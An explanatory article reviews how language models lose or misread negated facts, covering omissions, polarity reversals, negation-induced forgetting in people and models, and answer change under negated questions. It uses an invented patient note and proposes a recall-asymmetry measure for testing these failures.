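# When language models lose negated facts: risks for answers, summaries and decisions, and how to test for them

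## What does it mean for a model to lose a negated fact?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one piece at a time by predicting each piece from everything before it. People use them to answer questions about documents and summarize long records, and in medicine and law they increasingly rely on the results to make decisions. These uses all require facts to stay accurate when they move from one text to another. Many of those facts are negated, such as "the nurse did not give the drug" or "the policy does not cover floods." Dropping a single short word often turns a negated statement into its opposite, which makes it fragile in a way that an ordinary statement is not.

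An affirmed fact is a statement that something is the case. A negated fact is a statement that something is not the case. Polarity is the difference between them: whether a statement affirms or denies. One invented patient note will serve as the example throughout:

> Allergic to latex; not allergic to penicillin; scan showed no bleeding.

The note holds one affirmed fact and two negated ones, since the "no" before "bleeding" does the same job as a "not".

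Affirmative and negative sentences are symmetrical in logic but not in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) traces this observation back to Plato, who thought negative sentences were less specific and less informative. For example, "Paris isn't the capital of Spain" rules out one city and leaves all the others. The same entry quotes the linguist Geurts, who says negative expressions "take longer to process, cause more errors, and are harder to retain", though he is describing people rather than language models. In medicine, however, a negative statement can be the most useful line on the page, such as "not allergic to penicillin" when someone may be about to prescribe it.

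Every "not" also has a scope, the part of the sentence that it applies to. In the note, the semicolon shows that the "not" doesn't apply to the latex. Scope can also be ambiguous. "All the boys didn't leave", one of the encyclopedia's examples, can mean that none of them left or only that some stayed. "All the scans didn't show bleeding" is ambiguous in the same way, and misreading it could do more harm. The last item in the note, "Scan showed no bleeding", presupposes that somebody did a scan. "It is not the case that a scan showed bleeding" would also be true of a patient whom nobody had scanned. Bertrand Russell made the same point about the baldness of a non-existent king of France. A summary that replaces the first wording with the second keeps the negation but no longer tells the reader that a scan was done.

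### Facts from the weights and facts from the page

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) distinguishes parametric knowledge, which training embeds in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), from contextual knowledge, which comes from the text the user supplies. A model's weights can hold the fact that antibiotics do not cure colds, but the fact that a particular patient is not allergic to penicillin appears only in the note the user supplies.

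Augenstein points out that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested this conflict by giving models a false statement, for example that the capital of Poland is London. They then asked for the capital and recorded whether the model favoured the false answer or the true one. In a variation, they wrote that the capital is *not* London, so a model that took the "not" into account would have no reason to answer London.

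The smallest model tested from the Pythia family, a set of open research models from 2023, favoured the false city in 96% of prompts without the "not" and in 97% with it, so the city's name determined its answer and the negation had almost no effect. The largest Pythia model dropped from 51% to 9%, so it did respond to the "not". But when the researchers placed a run of true statements about other countries' capitals between the statement and the question, the drop shrank from 42 percentage points to 12. These models are old and small, so the figures are not a forecast for a 2026 system, but they show that a "not" in the prompt can have almost no effect on the answer.

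When a model loses a negation, it can be hard to tell whether the resulting claim came from the supplied text or from the model's weights. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) uses a behavioural definition: output that follows from the supplied text counts as contextual knowledge, and any other output counts as parametric. Suppose the note says a patient is not allergic to penicillin, and the model writes "allergic to penicillin". This counts as parametric because it does not follow from the note, but the model probably copied "allergic" and "penicillin" from the note and dropped the "not". Anyone using this definition to audit for lost negations would therefore attribute many of them to the wrong cause.

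### Four different failures

Suppose a model turns the patient note into a discharge summary that reads "Allergic to latex. Scan showed no bleeding." Both statements are true, but the summary leaves out the patient's denial of a penicillin allergy, and nothing in it shows that a fact is missing. This is an omission, a fact in the source that does not appear in the output.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions in the clinical notes that AI "scribes" draft from consultations. Their companion audit of three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes, and missing or wrong allergy and medication information formed the largest group. That figure pools missing entries with wrong ones, so it doesn't show whether denials fare worse. Their work also shows that omission comes in degrees. Of 1,791 facts they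 located in clinical notes, 574 appeared in more than one place, so removing one sentence often leaves some trace of the fact. If the patient's longer record also mentions that she took amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, last spring without trouble, a careful reader can infer most of the lost denial, though a hurried reader won't.

A summary that reads "allergic to latex and penicillin" has a different fault. It keeps the fact about penicillin but reverses its polarity. Changing the latex allergy to "not allergic to latex" would also be a polarity reversal, and a more dangerous one if the surgeon then puts on latex gloves. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) contains a real case. The source text stated that dry needling combined with physical therapy "provides no added benefit" for chronic neck pain, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model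 of an earlier generation, answered "Yes" when asked whether the combination provided additional benefit.

A model can also correctly negate something and then fail to mention it later in the conversation. Suppose a nurse asks, "Did the scan show bleeding?" and the model correctly answers "No." When the nurse later asks for everything it remembers about the patient, the model leaves out the scan. Psychologists call this negation-induced forgetting, which means remembering something less well after correctly answering "no" to a question about it than after correctly answering "yes". Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025), in *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, describe the original finding in people. Participants saw someone drink white wine, and those who correctly denied that it was red were more likely to forget the wine altogether than those who correctly confirmed that it was white.

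The fact that went missing there, "She drank white wine," is an affirmed one, and the only negation was in the reply to a question. The same could happen to the latex allergy in the note if someone asked, "Is penicillin the thing she's allergic to?" Searching the source text for the word "not" would never find the facts at risk, because the risk comes from the questions people ask about them.

Finally, a model can miss a "not" in the question. Asked "Which of the two substances is she *not* allergic to?", it answers "latex", as though the "not" were absent. It has lost nothing from the note, and may well answer correctly if the nurse asks directly about penicillin. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, reported this insensitivity to the presence of negation in GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and newer models still show it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026),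 in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight recent models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the original answer was correct, the models repeated it for the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Their measure is the answer change rate, the share of correctly answered questions whose answer changes once the question is negated. A high rate is good. The measure is lenient, since almost any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer, whereas the question about the two substances has exactly one.

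### "Not allergic", "not recorded", and nothing at all

After the omission described above, the summary does not mention penicillin. Saying nothing about a claim differs from denying it, and both differ from stating explicitly that nobody has established whether it is true.

| What the record contains | What it supports | What a reader wrongly infers if the states merge |
|---|---|---|
| "Not allergic to penicillin" | Someone looked into it and the answer was no | That the question is open, so staff ask again or avoid a drug she can take |
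| "Penicillin allergy: not recorded" | Nobody has established the answer | That she is not allergic, so she may get a drug that nobody checked |
| No mention of penicillin | It depends on what the record was meant to cover | Either of the above, with no sign that it is a guess |

Medical record-keeping has long had to deal with this. HL7, the body behind a widely used standard for exchanging health records, distinguishes three cases in its *Resource AllergyIntolerance*: a record may affirm that a patient has no known allergies, omit allergies because they are not relevant to the document, or state that nobody reviewed them. The standard also allows specific denials such as "No latex allergy". HL7's companion code list, *List Empty Reasons* (2023), gives separate reasons for an empty list, including "nil known", "not asked", "withheld" and "unavailable" (for instance, because the patient is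 unconscious). HL7 defines "nil known" as a clinician's judgement after reasonable investigation and warns against treating it as a computer's default. England's guidance, NICE's *Recording drug allergy status in electronic medical records*, is coarser, with three options: "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain".

Real systems don't always follow these rules. According to Oracle's documentation, its health-record software has codes for "no known allergies" but returns nothing for "not asked". A model that reports "no allergies" from that empty response has invented a denial. Paper records have a similar problem. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* covers 79 patients without a documented allergy. Drug charts contained an explicit denial for 78 of them, but clinical notes did so for only 19. A model that summarises only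 the clinical notes would find no denial for most of these patients, even though their drug charts contain one.

A missing fact sometimes justifies a "no". If the note began "Complete list of allergies: latex", a reader could fairly conclude that the patient has no known penicillin allergy. Database researchers call it a closed-world assumption when a missing fact counts as false, and an open-world assumption when it stays unknown. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) make the choice between the two depend on the question. A missing fact justifies a "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. A complete list of *drug* allergies would show whether the patient has a known penicillin allergy, but not whether they have a latex allergy.

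They then tested whether models answer "no" only when the evidence is sufficient, using pairs of items that had the same question and visible facts but differed in how complete the evidence was. With plain prompting, models wrongly gave a firm "no" on insufficient evidence in 37.2% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 40.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76.0% for Gemma-4-12B. Stating the rule in the prompt cut these rates to 26.9%, 13.3% and 44.6%, but Haiku then more often answered "unknown" where a "no" was justified.

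All three are small or inexpensive models. Stronger models can do better when the prompt states how to interpret "not". Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, wrote logic puzzles whose answers depend on that interpretation. Under one interpretation, failing to prove a claim counts as evidence that it is false. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the prompt's interpretation on every item in the main test set, while the best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. However, the puzzles were synthetic and the prompt named the rule, whereas a patient note rarely comes with instructions for interpreting missing information.

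### Recall asymmetry

The suspicion that models lose denials more readily than affirmations is a claim about a difference, so it needs a measure of a difference. Recall asymmetry is the loss rate for negated facts minus the loss rate for matched affirmed facts:

**Recall asymmetry = P(lost | negated) − P(lost | affirmed)**

P(lost | negated) is the probability that a fact is lost given that it is negated. The effect of polarity is this probability minus P(lost | affirmed), the same probability for matched affirmed facts. Zero means that polarity makes no difference, and a positive value means that negated facts are lost more often. Matched facts form a minimal pair, two items that differ only in polarity, such as the same note once with "allergic to penicillin" and once with "not allergic to penicillin". Comparing a stated latex allergy with a denied penicillin allergy elsewhere in the note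 would mix up the effect of polarity with the effects of the substance and its place in the note.

"Lost" covers both omissions and reversals, and each needs its own subtraction. Take 20 minimal pairs and an invented model that summarises all 40 notes:

| | Kept | Omitted | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 negated facts | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| 20 affirmed facts | 15 | 2 | 3 |

For omissions the asymmetry is 6/20 − 2/20 = 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20. For reversals it is 1/20 − 3/20 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10. Pool them and the result is 7/20 − 5/20 = +0.10, which looks like a mild problem with denials. What the model actually does is drop denials three times as often as affirmations and, less often, turn real allergies into denied ones. Those are two separate problems, and the pooled figure hides the one more likely to hurt somebody. (Twenty pairs are too few to trust gaps of this size in practice; how many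 a real test needs is a question of its design.)

A model can't reverse a fact it has omitted, so omitting many negated facts leaves fewer to reverse. Among the facts that appeared in the summaries, the model reversed 1 of 14 negated facts (7%) and 3 of 18 affirmed facts (17%). The affirmed facts have the higher reversal rate whether or not omitted facts are counted. With heavier omission, the two methods might give different results, and reporting both takes little effort.

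The subtraction also works for negation-induced forgetting if you sort the facts by whether the model answered "no" or "yes" about them, rather than by the source's wording. It doesn't suit cases where the model ignores the "not" in a question, because no fact has been lost. The answer change rate is a better measure for those.

A model can lose many negated facts without having a recall asymmetry. If it loses 12 of 20 negated facts and 12 of 20 affirmed ones, its recall asymmetry is zero, but it is still useless for summarising patient notes. More care with the word "not" would not make it usable, because it loses facts of both kinds. The clinical question-answering study shows how easily a high overall error rate can be confused with an asymmetry. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 31.6% of the narrative-guideline questions whose correct answer was "No", but it was right on only 56.3% of all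 the narrative questions. The gap suggests that denials were harder, but the questions differed in much more than polarity, so we can't tell how much of the gap the negation caused.

The opposite mistake is to treat a low error rate as reassuring. Capuano and colleagues found no effect of polarity on what Llama-3-70B recalled, but the model forgot so little that the study could have missed a modest effect. If a model loses 2 of 100 negated facts and none of their affirmed partners, the asymmetry is only 0.02, even though every fact it loses is a negated one.

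## Do people forget what they have denied, and do language models?

People do tend to forget what they have denied, and several experiments have reproduced the effect, though it is small. For language models, the only evidence is one short paper on three older systems, only one of which showed a clear effect. Nearly all of this work is about what happens after somebody answers "no" to a question, so the findings apply only partly to reading a "not" in a document.

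### Four experiments on people

Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014), in *If You Negate, You May Forget*, showed 40 undergraduates an eight-minute video tour of an apartment. Immediately afterwards, the students judged 16 statements about objects in the video. Half gave an object's true feature ("The carpet in the bedroom was blue") and half gave a false one ("The carpet in the bedroom was yellow"). The researchers swapped the halves between groups of students so that an unusually forgettable object would affect both kinds of statement equally. After 20 minutes of unrelated work, the students took a second test, which listed the same 16 objects among 16 new ones and asked only whether each object had been in the apartment.

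The researchers took the objects that each student had judged correctly the first time and counted how many the student now reported as absent. Students reported 12.3% as absent after a correct "no" and 5.5% after a correct "yes". The effect is small in absolute terms. A typical student rejected about seven false descriptions and later reported slightly less than one of those seven objects as absent, about half an object more than after saying "yes".

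As with the white wine, people forgot something that really was there. The apartment had a carpet, and the false statement had even reminded them of it.

Three further experiments gave the same result with different comparisons and materials:

| Experiment | Students | Material | Final test | Forgotten after "no" | Forgotten after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Video of an apartment | Was the object there? | 12.3% | 5.5% |
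| 2 | 116, about a third of whom answered yes/no questions | Same video | Was the object there? | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 85 | Same video, six objects replaced in the tests | Was the object there? | 7.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 31 | 59 sentences about a student's morning | Free recall | 25.4% | 16.9% |

In Experiment 2, one group of students skipped the first test. They forgot 16.8% of the objects, three times the rate for students who had denied a false feature. Answering "no" about the carpet therefore helped people remember it better than not being asked about it, though less than answering "yes" did. Mayo and colleagues conclude that thinking about the object again strengthens the memory, but the denial reduces that benefit.

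The size of that gain is somewhat uncertain, because every object in the first test had really been in the apartment. A student who remembered only the question could work out that the object must have been there, while students who skipped the first test had no such clue. Mayo and colleagues point out that the same clue would also have offset some of the forgetting after a "no", so they expect the forgetting to be worse outside the laboratory, though they have no field data to support this.

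In Experiment 3 the students believed that another participant had written the questions. Some thought this person was a partner, some a rival, and some a partner who had watched the video at four times the normal speed. None of this made a detectable difference.

Experiment 4 is the most useful of the four for comparison with language models, because it used text and free recall. The students read 59 sentences about a typical morning and imagined each scene. They then judged 20 statements, did something else for 20 minutes, and had 12 minutes to write down everything they remembered. One sentence described a neighbour on the bus reading an article. Students who had correctly rejected "The student next to you was reading a book" got credit if they later mentioned the neighbour reading anything. Even with this generous scoring, students failed to recall 25.4% of the details after a "no", against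 16.9% after a "yes". In the terms used for summaries, these were omissions and hardly ever reversals, since false versions made up less than 1% of what students recalled.

The switch to free recall also answers an objection to the first three experiments. They used the same "yes" and "no" keys in both tests, so a student might have remembered pressing "no" for the carpet and pressed it again. In free recall, students wrote on a blank sheet of paper, so they could not repeat an earlier key press.

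A harder objection is that some students may have forgotten the carpet before anyone asked about it, and answered "no" because nothing about a yellow carpet sounded familiar. Their "no" would count as correct and the second test would show the carpet as forgotten, but the denial would not have caused the forgetting. Mayo and colleagues reply that students should then have made fewer errors on "no" questions than on "yes" questions, since forgetting an object leads to a correct "no" but also to a wrong answer when the right one is "yes". The error rates did not differ significantly in any of the four experiments. The objection still has some force in Experiment 1, where students made errors on 12.2% of the "no" questions and 17.1% of the "yes" questions, a five-point gap that is close to the seven-point gap in forgetting. In Experiment 4, the effect appeared even though the error rate was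 slightly higher for "no" questions (8.3%) than for "yes" questions (7.3%).

### Denials that create memories

An earlier study with almost the same set-up found the opposite. Fiedler, Armbruster and colleagues (1996), in *Do you really know what you have seen?*, also showed people a film of an apartment, but asked about objects that were not in it. People who had correctly said there was no umbrella stand, for instance, later "remembered" one more often than absent objects that no question had mentioned. These false memories became more common over time. Questions that assumed the object was there produced more false memories than open questions did.

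The results are compatible because one team asked about absent things and the other about false features of present things. Suppose a scan shows a bleed on the right side of the brain, and a doctor correctly answers "no" when asked whether it was on the left. This is like the carpet question, and the risk is that the doctor later forgets the bleed. If the scan is clear and the doctor correctly answers "no" to "Was there a bleed?", this is like the umbrella stand question, and the risk is that the doctor later remembers a bleed that never happened. Mayo and colleagues suggest that rejecting an absent object is a weak denial because it rests only on finding no memory, and that it leaves the image the question created. Rejecting a false feature, they suggest, draws on a real memory, which the denial may then suppress. They did not test this explanation.

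Unlike those two set-ups, the one in *There was not, they did not* (Maciuszek and Polczyk, 2017) includes negations in the source. Students heard a one-minute description of a new house that affirmed six objects, denied six ("there is no porch") and left six unmentioned. The researchers rotated the objects between these three roles. Students then marked each of the 18 objects as present or not present, either after a short distraction or a week later.

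| Objects marked "present", out of six | After a few minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed in the description | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Denied in the description | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Never mentioned | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Within minutes, the students correctly treated a denied object much like one they had never heard of. A week later, they reported half of the denied objects as present, because they remembered the objects but not that the speaker had denied them. For objects expected in a house, such as tables and lamps, they no longer reliably distinguished what the speaker had affirmed from what the speaker had denied.

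This experiment is the closest of those on people described here to the line "not allergic to penicillin" in a patient note, and it found reversals. It is less certain that the "not" caused them. Maciuszek and Polczyk acknowledge that hearing an object's name might be enough, and a follow-up, *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item* (2019), found as much false recall when the text only implied that an object was missing, for example by expressing a wish for one, as when it said so directly. The result is also hard to apply to models because the reversals appeared only after a week away from the text, whereas a model summarising a note has the note in its input.

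### Inhibition or interference?

Mayo and colleagues say that none of their experiments identifies why rejecting "yellow" damages the memory of a carpet, but they guess that the mechanism is inhibition. On this account, a person who reads "The carpet was yellow" briefly pictures a yellow carpet, rejects the picture, and in suppressing it also suppresses the memory of the carpet.

The guess has some support from reaction times. Beltrán, Liu and de Vega (2021), in *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations*, review experiments in which people read a sentence and then respond to a word or picture from it. They respond more slowly, and make more errors, if the sentence negated the idea. But this is only indirect evidence about the forgotten carpet. The delays concern working memory and the negated idea itself, while people forget the carpet 20 minutes later and nobody negated it. Mayo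 and colleagues also mention a 1989 experiment by MacDonald and Just, who tested whether reading "no bread" made people slower to respond to "butter". It had no significant effect, so the experiment did not provide evidence that suppression spreads from one idea to related ones.

The rival explanation is associative interference. The more things a person has linked to one idea, the harder it is to retrieve any one of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. Someone who answers "yes" to "The ashtray was empty" has one ashtray in mind. Someone who answers "no" to "The ashtray was full" has both an empty ashtray and a full one in mind, and each makes the other harder to retrieve. If this is right, the word "no" does not itself impair memory, and any question that introduced a false alternative would have the same effect.

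Experiment 2 partly tested this. A third group of students chose between the two features ("The carpet in the bedroom was: blue/yellow"), so they encountered the false alternative without rejecting a whole statement. They forgot 3.2% of the objects, a rate between those for "yes" and "no" and not significantly different from either.

Zang, Beltrán and colleagues (2023), in *The negation-induced forgetting effect remains even after reducing associative interference*, designed a better test. They first reproduced the original finding with a story about one person. They then wrote a story about two people and made false statements by attributing real events to the wrong person. The affirmed and denied statements therefore had the same content, and no invented detail competed with a real one. People still recalled less about the statements they had denied than about those they had affirmed.

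This reduces interference, as the title claims, but does not remove it. If only Jordi studies informatics, the false statement "Montse studies informatics" links informatics to a second person, unlike the true statement about Jordi. The true statement also repeats the correct pairing, so part of the advantage of "yes" may come from people having read the fact twice.

*Negation induced forgetting beyond semantic associative interference* (Beltrán, 2025) reports on two newer procedures that match the complexity of "yes" and "no" answers. Beltrán concedes that interference may have contributed to the earlier results but found that negation still led to more forgetting. The report covers negation as a word in a statement as well as "no" as an answer, which would make the effect much more relevant to written records. However, it is a conference abstract without figures, and Beltrán also co-wrote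 the two-person study and the review that argues for inhibition. A replication by researchers with no stake in either theory would be stronger evidence than another from the same group.

Negation may also help memory in some settings. *Presentation at TeaP 2026 in Tübingen* (2026), a notice from the German research centre TRR 318 about a talk by the psycholinguist Amit Singh, describes eye-tracking studies in which a negation that contrasts one action with another directed people's attention to events and supported their memory of them. The finding that negation harms human memory is therefore limited to people who reject a false description of something real.

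### The same experiment on language models

Capuano and colleagues adapted the two-person story for chatbots and treated each separate conversation as one participant. They began with a pilot study of ChatGPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in a university psychology course. A conversation went as follows:

1. The model received a story of 62 short sentences about two students, Montse and Jordi. Forty-four were experimental sentences, eight were fillers that the analysis ignored, and ten were baseline sentences that no question touched.
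2. The model judged 22 statements with "Yes" or "No". "The person who is a psychology student is Montse" called for a "yes". "The person who is an informatics student is Montse" called for a "no", because the informatics student is Jordi. In a second version of the materials, the facts that had called for a "yes" called for a "no" and vice versa.
3. In about half of the conversations, the model then wrote some Python code, to stand in for the distracting task that people get.
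4. The researchers asked it to recall as much of the story as possible.

They scored recall by dividing each sentence into a character, a verb and an object, and giving one point for each part the model reproduced. Memory failure was the share of points it missed, counting only facts it had judged correctly in step 2. This scoring is stricter than that in Mayo's free-recall experiment, where any mention was enough. A model that wrote "Montse is an informatics student" would presumably lose the point for the character and keep the other two, so the measure combines leaving a fact out with attaching it to the wrong person.

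The researchers calculated from the pilot that they would need at least 80 conversations to detect an effect of that size reliably. They registered their plan in advance, then ran 100 conversations each with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Every conversation included the distracting task, which was now a web page for a finance tracker.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 (pilot) | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B |
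|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy when the right answer was "yes" | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the right answer was "no" | 83% | 95% | 95% |
| Extra memory failure after "no" | Significant, p = .03 | 0.011, p = .058 | 0.001, p = .92 |
| Baseline sentences against judged ones | No significant difference, p = .21 | No significant difference, p = .092 | Baseline recalled worse by 0.044, p < .05 |

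A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if polarity had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The difference is significant for ChatGPT-3.5, just short of significant for GPT-4o-mini, and far from significant for Llama-3-70B.

Even if the effect in GPT-4o-mini is real, it is small. The coefficient corresponds to a failure rate about 1.1 percentage points higher after a "no" than after a "yes". If half of the 22 statements called for a "no", the facts behind them were worth at most 33 points per conversation, so the model lost about a third of a point more than it would have after a "yes". The gap in Mayo's free-recall experiment was 8.5 percentage points. The scoring methods differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the GPT-4o-mini result doesn't suggest an effect as large as the one in people.

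### How much the three results can support

The positive result comes from the pilot, which had a small sample of 40 conversations. The two conditions account for only 37 of them (18 with the coding task and 19 without). Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because with few observations only a large estimate is significant. The calculation that 80 conversations were needed used the pilot's estimate without adjusting for this. If the true effect was smaller, 100 conversations may have been too few to detect it.

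ChatGPT-3.5 may have been handling some of the facts badly before it denied them. It was right on 83% of the statements that called for a "no" and on 75% of those that called for a "yes", a significant difference (p = .016). A model that answers "no" whenever it fails to connect a statement with the story would produce this pattern. Some of its correct denials would then concern facts it was already handling badly, and the denial would not be the cause of its poor recall of them later. The pattern doesn't prove that this happened, but the ChatGPT-3.5 data give no reason to rule it out. Mayo and colleagues could argue that their students had not forgotten the objects before the first test, because the students found the "no" questions no easier than the "yes" questions. The two newer models answered both kinds of statement about equally well, and neither showed a significant effect.

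Participants also have to be counted differently for models than for people. A consistent result across forty students is evidence about people in general, because each student is a different person. A hundred conversations with Llama-3-70B all sample the same weights and use versions of the same story. More conversations would show more precisely how Llama-3-70B handles Montse and Jordi, but they would reveal little about other stories and nothing about other models. The sample size for a claim about language models in general is therefore the number of models tested, which is three.

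The null results are weak too. Capuano and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect in both newer models, meaning scores too high to show a real difference between conditions. The human research had the same problem. In Experiment 2, students remembered eight of the 15 analysed objects perfectly, and when Mayo and colleagues compared "no" with "yes" object by object, the difference was no longer significant (p = .16). For Experiment 3, they replaced five objects that everyone had remembered and one that nearly half the students had forgotten, and the object-by-object difference was significant again (p = .02). Nobody has made an equivalent change to the test items for GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3-70B. Llama's scores had some room to differ, since it recalled the baseline sentences 4.4 points worse than the judged ones, but that room may have been mostly among sentences that nobody had asked about.

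Those baseline sentences are the closest equivalent to the group of students who skipped the first test. Any question about an object helped people remember it much better, though a "no" helped less than a "yes". None of the three models showed both effects. Llama-3-70B benefited from the questions, but it made no difference whether the answer was "yes" or "no". ChatGPT-3.5 showed a difference between "yes" and "no" but no significant benefit from the questions.

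The comparison also can't isolate the effect of a "no", because it sets the baseline against all the judged sentences together. A separate comparison of the denied facts with the baseline is needed to tell whether denying a fact harms its recall, or whether affirming it helps and denying it does nothing. The baseline sentences also have different content (such as "Montse has a cheerful character"), so some of them may be easier or harder to recall. Mayo's comparison, by contrast, used the same objects for students who had answered questions and students who had not.

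Repetition is an even simpler explanation for models than for people. After a "yes", the conversation contains the fact twice, once in the story and once in the statement that the model confirmed. After a "no", it contains the correct pairing of Jordi with informatics once, along with a false pairing with Montse. A model asked to retell the story might favour whatever the conversation has stated most often, even if answering "no" has no effect of its own. Having the model reject "Jordi is not an informatics student" could separate the effect of repetition from that of answering "no", because the right answer is still "no" but the statement pairs the right person with the right subject.

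The false pairing could also do harm by itself, though the available evidence suggests a different kind of harm. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts in the form "The person is in the location" and then asked about true pairs and reshuffled ones. As each person and place appeared in more facts, from one up to 20, the models still recognised almost all the true pairs but accepted more of the false ones. If this interference carries over from yes/no recognition to free recall, a false statement about Montse should be more likely to make a model credit her with Jordi's degree than leave the degree out. The component scoring could distinguish these outcomes, but Capuano and colleagues report only the combined failure rate.

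They warn that a model with this bias might "selectively forget negated information", but the experiment did not test this. Jordi's degree is an affirmed fact, so even a strong effect in all three models would not have shown that the models lose "not allergic to penicillin" from a note more often than "allergic to latex".

### Forgetting with the text still in view

Mayo's students took the second test after the video was over, but the story was still in the conversation when ChatGPT-3.5 recalled it. A language model can draw on any earlier text that fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and the story's sixty-two short sentences fit easily.

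"Forgetting" may therefore be the wrong word. A chatbot asked to recall as much of a story as possible produces a retelling, and most retellings leave something out. The difference after a "no" could come from what the model includes in the retelling, while every fact is still available to it. The procedure ended with the free recall, so it could not distinguish omission from forgetting. A follow-up question would have helped. If the model left out Jordi's degree but then answered "informatics" when asked what Jordi studies, it had not lost the fact.

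Other research confirms that models fail to use text that is still in their context. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models working on demanding tasks failed to follow formatting instructions that remained visible, and repeating the instruction just before the answer restored much of the lost compliance. Li and Wang (2026) studied recall more directly in *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*. They gave a model several related items, had it elaborate on one, and then tested its recall of the others. Recall dropped by 11.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, an open Chinese model from 2024, and by 24.9 points for the 72-billion version.

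A further instruction to list every item by name recovered 98% to 100% of the missing items, so the models had kept access to them. When Li and Wang instead gave the same list of names before the elaboration, it recovered only half as much for the smaller model and made the larger one slightly worse.

They did not test negation, but their result makes negation-induced forgetting in models more plausible than the Llama-3-70B result alone would suggest, because it shows that text a model generates mid-conversation can change what it later recalls from the beginning. The larger model also had the larger drop, so greater size does not necessarily protect against forgetting. However, elaborating on an item takes far more text than the single word "No", so answering "No" may have a much smaller effect.

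When a nurse asks a model for everything it has on a patient and the answer omits a latex allergy, the model may have lost the fact or may not have selected it. The omission is the same for the nurse either way, but the cause matters a lot to whoever has to fix the problem. Asking for a complete list of allergies should bring the fact back if it is still available, but no prompt will recover it if it is lost.

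Some systems do forget text, because they lose access to the original. An assistant given more material than it can hold may replace the earlier part with a summary and continue from that. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, tested a severe version, in which a model could store only four short notes about what it had read and had to answer from the notes alone. On several tasks its scores fell towards human levels, though its errors still differed from human ones. People who misremembered a string of digits usually got the length right, while the model often cut the string short. The study did not compare affirmed facts with negated ones, but this four-note setup would be a natural way to test for a difference.

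Without that restriction, the researchers found close to perfect memory. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ten memory tasks from psychology, including one that asked them to read a short story and reproduce it in as much detail as possible. All the models scored near the ceiling on all ten. The models could repeat 20 digits in order, while the study's 50 human participants averaged about seven. The story task was scored on overall similarity in meaning, which would barely change if one fact were lost, so the score could have missed a small polarity effect. A large effect is unlikely, because the models reproduced nearly everything.

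Capuano and colleagues released their paper for a workshop in February 2025, calling it "a preliminary step". Nobody appears to have published a replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. Repeating the experiment unchanged would probably not help, because a current model would recall almost all of the 62 sentences whatever it had answered about them. A useful replication would need a text long or dense enough for the model to fail to recall some of the facts it had affirmed. The text would also need to contain denials of its own, which the story of Montse and Jordi was not designed to test.

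## Do models answer correctly when the question or the source text contains a negation?

Often they do not. Even when models know the relevant fact, they frequently answer a question containing "not" as though the word were absent, and commercial models from 2026 still do this. Most of the evidence is about how models understand the question, where the model knows the fact but gives it in reply to a question that asked for something else. Only a few experiments put the "not" in the source text, as the patient note does. Those experiments provide more direct evidence about recall, but they used older or smaller models.

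### Anything but Madrid

Yoon and colleagues took questions from six existing test sets and negated each one in up to four ways, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". This gave them 105,048 pairs, counting every negated version separately. Two of the sets cover real-world facts, two cover pictures ("What is not the color of the clean shirt?"), and two cover invented people described in accompanying documents.

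The scoring had three steps, each using only the cases that passed the one before. The first checked whether the model answered the original question correctly. The second checked whether its answer changed when the question was negated. The third checked whether the new answer was still the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

| Model | Original answer right | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
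|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |

These are averages over six test sets, or four for OLMo and Llama, which cannot read images. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer for about 40% of the questions it had answered correctly when the question asked for something else. GPT-5.6 Luna did so slightly more than half the time. The last column shows that the models rarely produced nonsense and usually either handled the "not" sensibly or ignored it.

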